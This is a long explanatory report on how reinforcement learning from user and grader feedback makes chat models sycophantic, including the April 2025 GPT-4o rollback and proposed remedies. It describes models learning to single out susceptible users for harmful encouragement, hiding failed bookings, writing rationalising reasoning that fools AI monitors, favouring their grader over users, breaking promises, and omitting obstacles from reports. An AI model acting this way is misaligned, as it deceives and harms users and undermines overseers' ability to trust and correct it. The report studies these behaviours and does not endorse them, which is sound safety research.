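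An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. This result is suggestive at most, because it comes from a single pair of models.

Some of the measured gap may come from style. An instruction to support the user tends to produce a more encouraging and assertive answer, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or tone. Some prompts are also poorly suited to testing agreement with false beliefs. One asks "What is your favorite color?" and suggests blue, which is not a false belief. Another template has the user suggest the correct answer, and if those prompts counted towards the 30 to 40%, some of the positive gaps came from rewarding correct answers.

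The theory assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited data and an optimiser that reaches the exact optimum, and no developer has either. The experiments use questions with a known answer, so they don't cover the moral disputes where Arena voters most strongly preferred validation. The reward models are also small and old by the standards of 2026, and companies use larger private ones.

The formula describes only the end point of training, and most runs stop well before reaching it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework could eventually show how much of a rise in sycophancy comes from the reward and how much from other features of training.

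### Rater data on true and false claims

Most published figures for how often raters prefer agreement cover all claims, including the many where the user was right. The reward gap concerns only false claims, so these figures can't be put straight into the formula.

Anthropic's crowdworker data illustrate how large the error can be. Over all claims, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the comparisons that weren't ties, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.35. With β at 10 and a base rate of 30%, the formula would predict a policy that agrees with falsehoods 94% of the time. For invalid claims about morals or relationships in the same data, the more agreeable answer won by 3.4 points instead of 10.6. If ties were equally common there, the reward difference would be about 0.11 and the formula would predict agreement 57% of the time.

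Even the lower figure isn't a forecast, because it assumes that all agreeing answers get the same score, and a reward model may carry a bonus for agreement over from valid claims to invalid ones. The only safe way to estimate the gap is to use the reward model to score responses to false claims, with answers like those the policy actually writes. The developer would also need to know β, since a gap of 0.20 could be trivial or serious depending on the optimisation pressure.

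### When the reward model is wrong about the raters

Everything so far applies to a reward model that has learned raters' preferences perfectly. Real reward models make mistakes, and strong optimisation also exploits those. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using one reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They trained other reward models on its choices and then optimised policies against these imperfect copies. The copy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation.

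In their experiments, adding a drift penalty raised the copy's score for a given distance from the base policy but did not measurably improve the gold score. Larger policies gained less from the optimisation than smaller ones, and the gap between the copy's score and the gold score was about the same for both.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports much the same curve in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

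More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so in theory a developer has to square the number of comparisons to increase the gain by about 41%. The pattern held both for best-of-N selection and for the exponential formula that Shapira and colleagues use, and it still held when simulated rater noise changed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted drift should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

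Such a limit would do little to prevent agreement. A policy that agrees with a claim 30% of the time needs a divergence of only ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2, on that prompt to agree every time. Aouad and colleagues tested pressures up to about 8. A policy can therefore become completely sycophantic on a question while staying well within a drift limit a developer might set for other reasons.

More data wouldn't remove the bias if raters really do prefer agreement. Extra comparisons would teach the reward model that preference more accurately and let the developer optimise harder against the reward model. Overoptimisation comes from errors in copying the raters and eventually produces answers that people like less, as happened with the twelfth version of Meta's social chat model. But if the reward model has correctly copied a preference for agreement, optimising for that preference produces answers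 that people like more.

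## How models learn which users and graders to please

A chat model's answer can depend on anything the user has written, so training can teach it to flatter some people and be candid with others. The formula for the trained policy applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt includes whatever users have revealed about themselves. Williams and colleagues found that a policy trained on user feedback can encourage the harmful plans of the few users who reward this, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

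### Training on simulated thumbs

The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down. They trained the model on these labels, had the new version talk to new users, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

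They trained the model with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of answers to the same prompt or a separate reward model. It makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely than under the starting model, and changes an answer's probability less strongly once it has already moved a long way. In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation, which needs pairs.

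Williams and colleagues wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations for four settings. In therapy-like conversations, users described a harmful urge and rated the chatbot well if it supported them. In political conversations, users asked questions that revealed their own views. In the third setting, users asked whether to try something risky. The simulation usually gave them a good experience if they went ahead, which raised their later ratings. The fourth setting was the booking assistant with the failing tool.

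At first every simulated user was susceptible, meaning that they could give harmful behaviour a good rating. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme, even though the starting model rarely misbehaved and the method can reinforce only answers that the policy produces. The therapy chatbot began to endorse the urges it had previously discouraged. The political chatbot, which was fairly sycophantic from the start, ended up agreeing with even the most extreme views. The advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of risky actions, and its users took those actions much more often.

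### Two susceptible users in a hundred

Few real people would reward a therapist for endorsing a harmful habit, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with a mix of susceptible and non-susceptible users. The chatbot received background notes, presented as its memory of the user, that described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on its advice and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to identify them and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving properly with the other 98%. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of susceptible users shrank.

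An average over all users almost completely hides a policy's learning to endorse harmful plans only with susceptible users. Suppose a policy starts by endorsing such plans 1% of the time with all users. Endorsement earns 0.5 points less reward than honest advice with ordinary users, but 2 points more with the 2% who are susceptible. It earns 0.45 points less on average, so a developer would expect training to reduce it. At an optimisation pressure of β = 5, the formula gives an endorsement rate below 0.1% with ordinary users and above 99% with susceptible ones, yet the overall rate rises only from 1% to 2.1%. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible users.

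Hired annotators are harder to exploit in this way. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Crowdworkers who also write the user's messages, as Anthropic's did, are an exception because those messages reveal something about them.

### Tests and filters that missed it

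Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through two sycophancy tests from the Anthropic team's 2023 study and a standard test for toxic language. One sycophancy test measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer, and the other measures whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users. The therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the starting model.

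The harmful behaviour carried over to topics the models had not trained on and sometimes to other settings. For example, a model trained to give advice also lied about bookings. The benchmarks did not detect it because they contain quiz questions and unfinished sentences rather than requests for support with a bad decision. To find it, a tester would have to look at conversations like those in training, which outsiders usually cannot see.

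The researchers then tried two remedies. They first mixed in preference data meant to teach safe behaviour, including the HH-RLHF comparisons, but this reduced the harm only slightly, even when the added data made up 75% of the training set. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The second remedy used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried giving the judge a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried counting rejected conversations as thumbs-down. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful examples, but the policy learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking setting, the policy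 stopped falsely reporting successful bookings and instead talked users out of travelling. The judge had difficulty detecting this, even though its instructions explained that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

Reading the model's reasoning may not solve the problem either. When Williams and colleagues asked a therapy model to write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found similar rationalisations in reasoning models that were later given rules conflicting with the goals they had been trained towards. An AI monitor that correctly flagged a violation from the final answer alone could approve the same answer after reading the reasoning. Written reasoning may not reveal what caused an answer, so these results don't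 show that the models intended to manipulate anyone.

### How much carries over to real products

The simulation is artificial in several ways. The booking tool failed every time, and the advice setting was designed to reward bad decisions. A language model playing a gullible patient may also reward harmful support far more consistently than a person would. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less because a small minority of real users with similar reactions would be enough for a model to learn the behaviour.

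Such a minority probably exists, because Claude users gave a thumbs-up to conversations that might distort their beliefs or choices. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of those ratings, also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes preferred the answer more likely to undermine the user's own judgement. Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to take seriously harmful actions occurred on companion apps, including Chai, whose makers trained on user feedback. These cases are only circumstantial evidence that the training caused the behaviour.

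The strength of the signal also matters. Only the top sixteenth of conversations in the simulation counted, so if the ratings were pooled and the susceptible 2% of users gave the highest ones, those users could have supplied almost a third of the thumbs-up labels. In a real product, their ratings might be lost among those that people gave for correct code or to end a chat politely.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) partly tests whether gains with simulated people carry over to real ones. El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that audiences played by GPT-4o-mini preferred. In the sales task, both the simulated audience and human participants, who made 925 comparisons, chose one trained Llama model's text over the original model's about 56% of the time. Harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons between trained and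 original models, though often from a low level. The largest relative increase was in disinformation, which rose 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The experiment shows that training for approval can make newer models less truthful, but it doesn't test whether they single out susceptible people, because the audiences judged the messages as a group.

The Llama model is also very small and old by current standards. Williams and colleagues saw similar changes in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on a frontier model or with real users. Recent work does show that larger, newer models respond to information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 prompts and found that a matching user profile placed directly before the prompt raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.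 Long, neutral text lowered it slightly, so the added length alone does not explain the increase.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden instruction to steer customers towards a particular option. Twelve of them used a customer's distress or money problems as an argument for that option. Among the nine open models, mentioning financial strain raised the rate of such arguments by 10 percentage points more than mentioning that money was no issue. GPT-6.1-sol hardly followed the hidden instruction. The models got their goal from an instruction, not from feedback, so the study shows that models can exploit a weakness a user discloses, but not that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would teach them to do so.

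### What happens when users look alike

Notes that describe a user as gullible make targeting easy, and Williams and colleagues tested subtler cues in a population where half the users were susceptible. When the notes were removed and the user's message contained only faint hints, the policy struggled to distinguish the two groups from a single message but managed it after two turns. It also learned an arbitrary cue, the user's favourite colour, faster than it had learned from descriptions of gullibility. When both groups opened with identical messages and differed only in later replies, 75% of conversations with susceptible users became harmful, compared with 20% with other users. The researchers didn't repeat these variants with 2% susceptible users. A policy that can't identify such a small group can gain much less reward from harmful advice, because most recipients will rate it poorly.

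The closest later test is *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning to be an empathetic listener, using simulated users' emotional reactions as the reward. They varied, from 0 to 50%, the share of simulated users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the models 1,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. The community had judged the poster to be at fault in half of them.

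Before training, the model cleared 34% of the posters at fault, meaning that it told them they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Each additional ten percentage points of validation-seeking users in training raised that rate by about 3 points, or 4 according to a second AI judge. Training without such users left the rate unchanged. The model could still distinguish posters at fault from those who were not as well as before, but it cleared both groups more often. Asking to be told if they were wrong barely helped posters at fault. The rate rose by 11 points for those who asked and by 13 points for those who did not.

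When Zhang and colleagues told the policy during training what each user wanted, it behaved more like the therapy chatbot. It judged validation seekers not at fault at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were, and was stricter with other users than the original model had been. The two studies are consistent if the outcome depends on how well the policy can identify the users who will reward validation.

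| What the policy could learn about users | Effect on susceptible or validation-seeking users | Effect on other users |
|---|---|---|
| Character notes, 2% susceptible (Williams and colleagues) | Harmful encouragement | Appropriate advice |
| Only their later replies, 50% susceptible (Williams and colleagues) | 75% of conversations harmful | 20% harmful |
| Their goal in words, 25% seeking validation (Zhang and colleagues) | Cleared at least 96% of the time | Those at fault cleared 5 to 31 points less often than before |
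| Little about their goal, 25 or 50% seeking validation (Zhang and colleagues) | Cleared more often | Also cleared more often, even when they asked for honesty |

Real conversations probably fall between these extremes. Few people announce that they want validation, but many reveal it over several messages, and products with a memory store it. A developer therefore needs to check for both a lower standard across all users and special treatment of a few. The usual benchmarks are little help in detecting either problem. On tests from the collection that Williams and colleagues used, the Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original, even though their rate of clearing posters who were at fault was 6 to 25 points higher.

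This study also relied on simulated users and a small model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues looked at six empathetic models released by other developers. Compared with the models they were built from, five of the six more often cleared posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the user mix, because the models also differed in their data and training methods.

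### Learning what the grader wants

In both experiments, the user who talked to the model also supplied the reward. In most reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a separate grader, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests, and the model may learn to work out what that grader rewards. This is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that aims for a high reward acts the same as one that aims to help the user.

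*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research, tested whether a model follows its grader or its users by changing what it believes they prefer. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents claimed that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite style. For the other copy, the researchers swapped the preferences. If both copies write in the style they believe the grader prefers, the model is following the grader rather than the user.

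The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They tested whether each version favoured the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions favoured the grader more strongly in all three comparisons. Results changed much less in comparisons that did not involve the grader, which makes it unlikely that later versions had just become better at absorbing the documents.

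In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were reversed. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%, so the effect of the model's beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

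The researchers measured coding style and honesty in tasks, so these results don't show that o3 became more flattering. But the late version sided with the grader against users, and how such a model treats a user's false claim would depend on what it thought the grader wanted. It might flatter the user if it expected a reward for user approval, or correct them frankly if it expected a penalty for flattery. Good results on a sycophancy test would then be weak evidence about its behaviour when it did not expect to be graded.

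The evidence comes from one training run of a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and the trend was weaker on two of the four main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on separate models trained to please the grader, the leadership or users. It correctly identified the first two, but the model trained to please users, the case closest to flattery, appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model.

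They suggest that the same approach could measure other traits. To measure sycophancy, one copy of a model could learn that graders reward agreement while users want to be corrected, and the other could learn the reverse. Both would then answer users who state something false. A large difference between their answers would suggest that the model's candour depends on what it expects to be rewarded for.

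## Release tests that measure approval, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer that keeps all user ratings out of training can still end up with a flattering model if it uses user approval to decide which version to release. Developers usually train several candidates and compare them. If they release the one users like best, they select for whatever made users like it, which may include flattery. OpenAI chose an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, this way and withdrew it within days. OpenAI has explained a good deal about the decision but has never published the measurements that would show what made the model so sycophantic.

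### Picking the most popular candidate

Releasing the winner of an A/B test is a form of best-of-*N* selection applied to whole models instead of single answers. It favours flattery if the candidates differ in how much they flatter and users even slightly prefer the ones that flatter more.

Suppose flattery and approval each follow a bell curve across candidate models, and the correlation between them is 0.3. The most popular of five candidates will then be, on average, 0.35 standard deviations more flattering than one picked at random, and the most popular of 27 will be 0.60 more flattering. These differences are small, but they can accumulate because the winner usually becomes the starting point for the next update. If every new batch varied as much as the first, five rounds with five candidates each would increase flattery by about 1.7 standard deviations.

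This kind of selection is weaker than training, since the developer can choose only among versions that already exist. It is also harder to diagnose, because an A/B test measures which model users prefer, but not why. Developers can also apply it before any user sees a candidate. Meta's heart model, for example, could screen new versions because its scores closely tracked the results of live tests.

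When thumbs ratings count in both training and the A/B test, the test is no longer an independent check. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether its answers have improved or only become more pleasing.

### Public leaderboards and Llama 4 Maverick

Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn its visitors' votes into a public ranking. A model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64% of the time. A high rank brings publicity, so developers have a reason to enter the version that voters like best.

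In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Maverick that people could download was a different model. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and they published more than 2,000 of that version's head-to-head contests. The Decoder (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version later ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o. Nobody appears to have checked whether the experimental version was also more sycophantic.

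The dispute soon widened to the site's rules. Researchers from several universities and Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard, reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could test many variants privately and publish only the best one's score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4 came out, and 10 from Google in early 2025. To test how much this could help, they entered two variants of one Cohere model that were good at slightly different things. The variants scored 1097 and 1059, which corresponds to a 55% win rate for the higher-scoring one, and nine other models ranked between them. Even two identical copies of a smaller model scored 1069 and 1052.

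The site's operator, now called Arena, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. It also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised scores by about 100 points, because the gain depended on a spread that the researchers had chosen. The paper's figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a 50% win rate to less than 52%, and it expects the gain to disappear as new votes arrive.

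That argument is about luck. Fresh votes correct for luck but not for a real difference in appeal. If a variant wins because it flatters voters, the next voters will probably like it too. Arena's operators see no fault in this. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they wrote that if private testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

Developers can also train models on votes and conversations from the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that raising the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. Arena points out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the gain does not show that people would have voted the same way.

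Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, still allows several private variants. A score now stays preliminary until enough people have voted after public release. A developer who wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. These rules deal with the Maverick problem, but a developer may still release whichever variant voters found most agreeable.

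### How OpenAI chose the April update

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It usually tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into one model. With the April update, it wanted to make the default personality feel "more intuitive and effective", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two public accounts. The update combined the new thumbs reward with fresher data and changes to memory.

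*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the selection that followed, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests of those versions, users preferred the answers from one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

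In its second, longer account, OpenAI explains why the other checks did not stop HH. Automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

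The remaining check was the staff who try out each new model by hand. OpenAI says some of them felt the model was "slightly" off, some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. According to the newspaper, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users. Three employees said the team opened a channel on the company's internal chat to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never entered the formal test results, but if the newspaper is right, OpenAI had a much more specific warning than it later described.

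OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well. It has since called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once about the model's extravagant praise. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

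A/B testers liked HH, but the model drew many complaints. Perhaps a compliment seems sincere until people compare responses and find that everyone is getting one. The loudest critics may also have been atypical, in which case most users still liked HH and the A/B test measured their approval correctly. OpenAI's explanation is that its A/B tests lacked signals that could reveal sycophancy in enough detail.

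### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI was certain about its decisions but much less certain about the cause, and it called its explanation of the training an "early assessment". Many retellings omit this qualification.

| Statement | How firmly OpenAI put it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | As fact |
| No release test tracked sycophancy | As fact |
| Users' positive reactions decided the launch | As fact |
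| The changes together weakened the main reward, which had been restraining sycophancy | "We believe" |
| User feedback amplified the shift towards agreeable answers | "Likely" |
| Each of the changes contributed | "May have played a part" |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | In some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

Adding a new reward can weaken an existing one even if nobody changes the existing one directly. If the weights must add up to one, giving a new signal 0.2 could cut a main reward's weight from 0.7 to 0.56. OpenAI did not publish its reward weights or say whether they work this way. It also did not publish results for a version trained without the thumbs reward, or sycophancy scores for the update and the model before it.

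### Thumbs, memory or the combination

The case that the thumbs reward helped cause the flattery is fairly strong. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In its first account, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Meta's experiment with hearts makes the mechanism plausible.

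But some of the flattery was older than the April update. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and those included the late March version, known internally as GG, that OpenAI went back to. A reward that OpenAI describes as new in April can't explain GG's sycophancy.

*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, a Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues that Low (2025) reposted, reports that GPT-4o was trained on side-by-side choices that ChatGPT offered users millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Versions trained heavily this way showed little improvement on internal science and reasoning tests, but one did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously on the Arena leaderboard. Engineers kept using the signals in later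 updates despite warnings from some staff. The article's sources are anonymous, but if they are right, users' approval was shaping GPT-4o well before OpenAI added the thumbs reward.

There is less evidence that memory contributed to the flattery. It plausibly could have, since models tend to agree more when they can see a profile of the user, but OpenAI, which could look at its own traffic, saw the effect only in some cases. OpenAI did not explain how fresher data might have mattered.

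OpenAI itself favoured the explanation that the changes caused the problem in combination, noting that each "had looked beneficial" when tested alone. Those results are weak evidence that each change was harmless, because none of the tests measured sycophancy. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 10% of the time and each of three changes doubles the odds of agreement. Any one change would raise the rate to 18%, and all three together would raise it to 47%. The combined model would seem to have gone wrong suddenly, even though each change affected the odds just as it would have alone.

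The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he said was the prompt in use before the fix, which included the line "Try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI says it changed the prompt to remove much of the harm quickly. But a new prompt can hide a tendency that came from training, so this does not show that the old wording caused the problem.

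OpenAI could separate these explanations by training eight versions of the model, one for each combination of the changes to feedback, memory and data. It would then give each version the same false claims and the same poor work to judge, under both the old and the new prompt. Outsiders don't have the models or data to do this. Until someone runs the experiment, the most reasonable reading is that the thumbs reward made an existing problem worse. The role of the A/B test is much less doubtful, because OpenAI says that users' reactions were the deciding factor in releasing the update.

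### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. It also said it would improve its A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

OpenAI kept its promise about sycophancy tests for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. In the system card, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI claims significant advances in reducing sycophancy. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for its direct successor, gpt-5-main, and 4 for the slower gpt-5-thinking, where lower is better. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* shows that sycophancy in early live tests of gpt-5-main fell by 69% among free users and 75%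 among paying users. The live figures matter more here because they come from an A/B test that OpenAI used to look for flattery as well as approval.

Independent testing supports this. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), researchers held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, and two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every one. In the ordinary chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. Results differed considerably when the researchers used the API, the interface for software that nearly all automated tests rely on. A low score on an automated test may therefore be weak evidence of how the product people use behaves.

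OpenAI has continued to add checks for harm to its live tests. Before releasing GPT-5.5 Instant, a later ChatGPT model, OpenAI reviewed its online experiments for undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, and saw no increase. Emotional reliance differs from sycophancy, but a model that users come to depend on could also look like a success in an ordinary A/B test.

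It is harder to judge whether OpenAI now blocks launches over behaviour, since the public rarely hears about models that companies hold back. The Journal article reports that in December 2025 executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2, but it does not mention sycophancy as one of the employees' concerns.

### What OpenAI says it optimises for

In its first account of the April update, OpenAI promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That August, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people accomplish what they came to do. It said it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

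Tracking return visits would not have caught the April problem, since HH won its A/B test partly because users came back more often. OpenAI's joint research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long study of 981 people, found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Frequent use is therefore a poor sign that someone is doing well, though the finding does not show that heavy use causes harm, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more.

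OpenAI still had commercial reasons to favour approval. It removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5. The newsletter Platformer called the resulting user backlash the largest in the company's history, and OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

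Two months later, in a memo quoted in the article that Low reposted, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena". The company said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances this feedback against expert review and safety checks. It has not published the weights needed to confirm this.

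OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, despite protests from users who disliked its successor's colder personality. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, which would be about 800,000 people based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025.

The latest models have drawn a different complaint. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but bad at working out what the user wants. Altman conceded in November 2026 that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and said it would prioritise this in upcoming releases. That could mean making them better at following instructions, which would help users, or making them more agreeable. The choice of release tests will help determine which one users get.

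### Sycophancy in current system cards

Recent system cards give outsiders only a partial picture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on health, hallucinations and alignment, which include tests of deception and of how the model handles conversations about mental health. No heading in those sections mentions sycophancy, though related tests may cover some of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update to two sister models, also lists a mental health benchmark. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the November card reports that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. Users might well prefer such a report until they discover what is missing, though the omissions need not come from seeking approval.

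Anthropic still reports on sycophancy by name. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, with a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. A developer that pushes too hard against flattery can produce a model that discourages people who deserve encouragement, and a test that counts only unwarranted agreement would score that as progress.

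Each company uses its own tests and compares its models with its own earlier ones, so the results don't show which company's model flatters least. The results are also hard to compare with the April 2025 update, because OpenAI has published no score for it.

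## Ways to take flattery out of the reward

Developers can try to reduce flattery when they collect ratings, assemble them into a dataset, score answers or combine several rewards. Most of these remedies have some supporting evidence, nearly all of it from small models. They also share the risk that a model may become less sycophantic by paying less attention to users who are right.

### Better-informed raters

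The simplest change is to have independent raters, rather than the users who asked the questions, judge the answers, since other people are less likely to share a user's mistake. The benefit is untested, but it should be largest for factual questions. It should be smaller for personal advice, because independent raters may still prefer a kind answer and they hear only the user's side of any dispute.

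Raters also need facts to check replies against. A developer could give them internet access, which Anthropic's crowdworkers lacked when they chose between replies to misconceptions. For an assistant that books flights, the developer could give raters the booking tool's error log.

Liang and colleagues showed raters the likely consequences of an answer. In their simulated shop, a language model works out what happens after the customer decides what to buy, and the rater sees the outcome before judging the conversation. The simulation does not rely on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by raising false hopes.

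Language models gave the ratings during training, but 200 people tested the trained models. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome.

| Result with human participants | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at the end of the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
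| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought, so an A/B test that used ratings from the end of the chat would not have detected the difference.

The effect on sycophancy itself was small. On a standard test where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the version trained on delayed ratings 0.667. The models had trained only on shopping conversations, so any transfer is encouraging. But shopping suits this method unusually well, because whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact and much easier to simulate than whether someone should have apologised to their sister.

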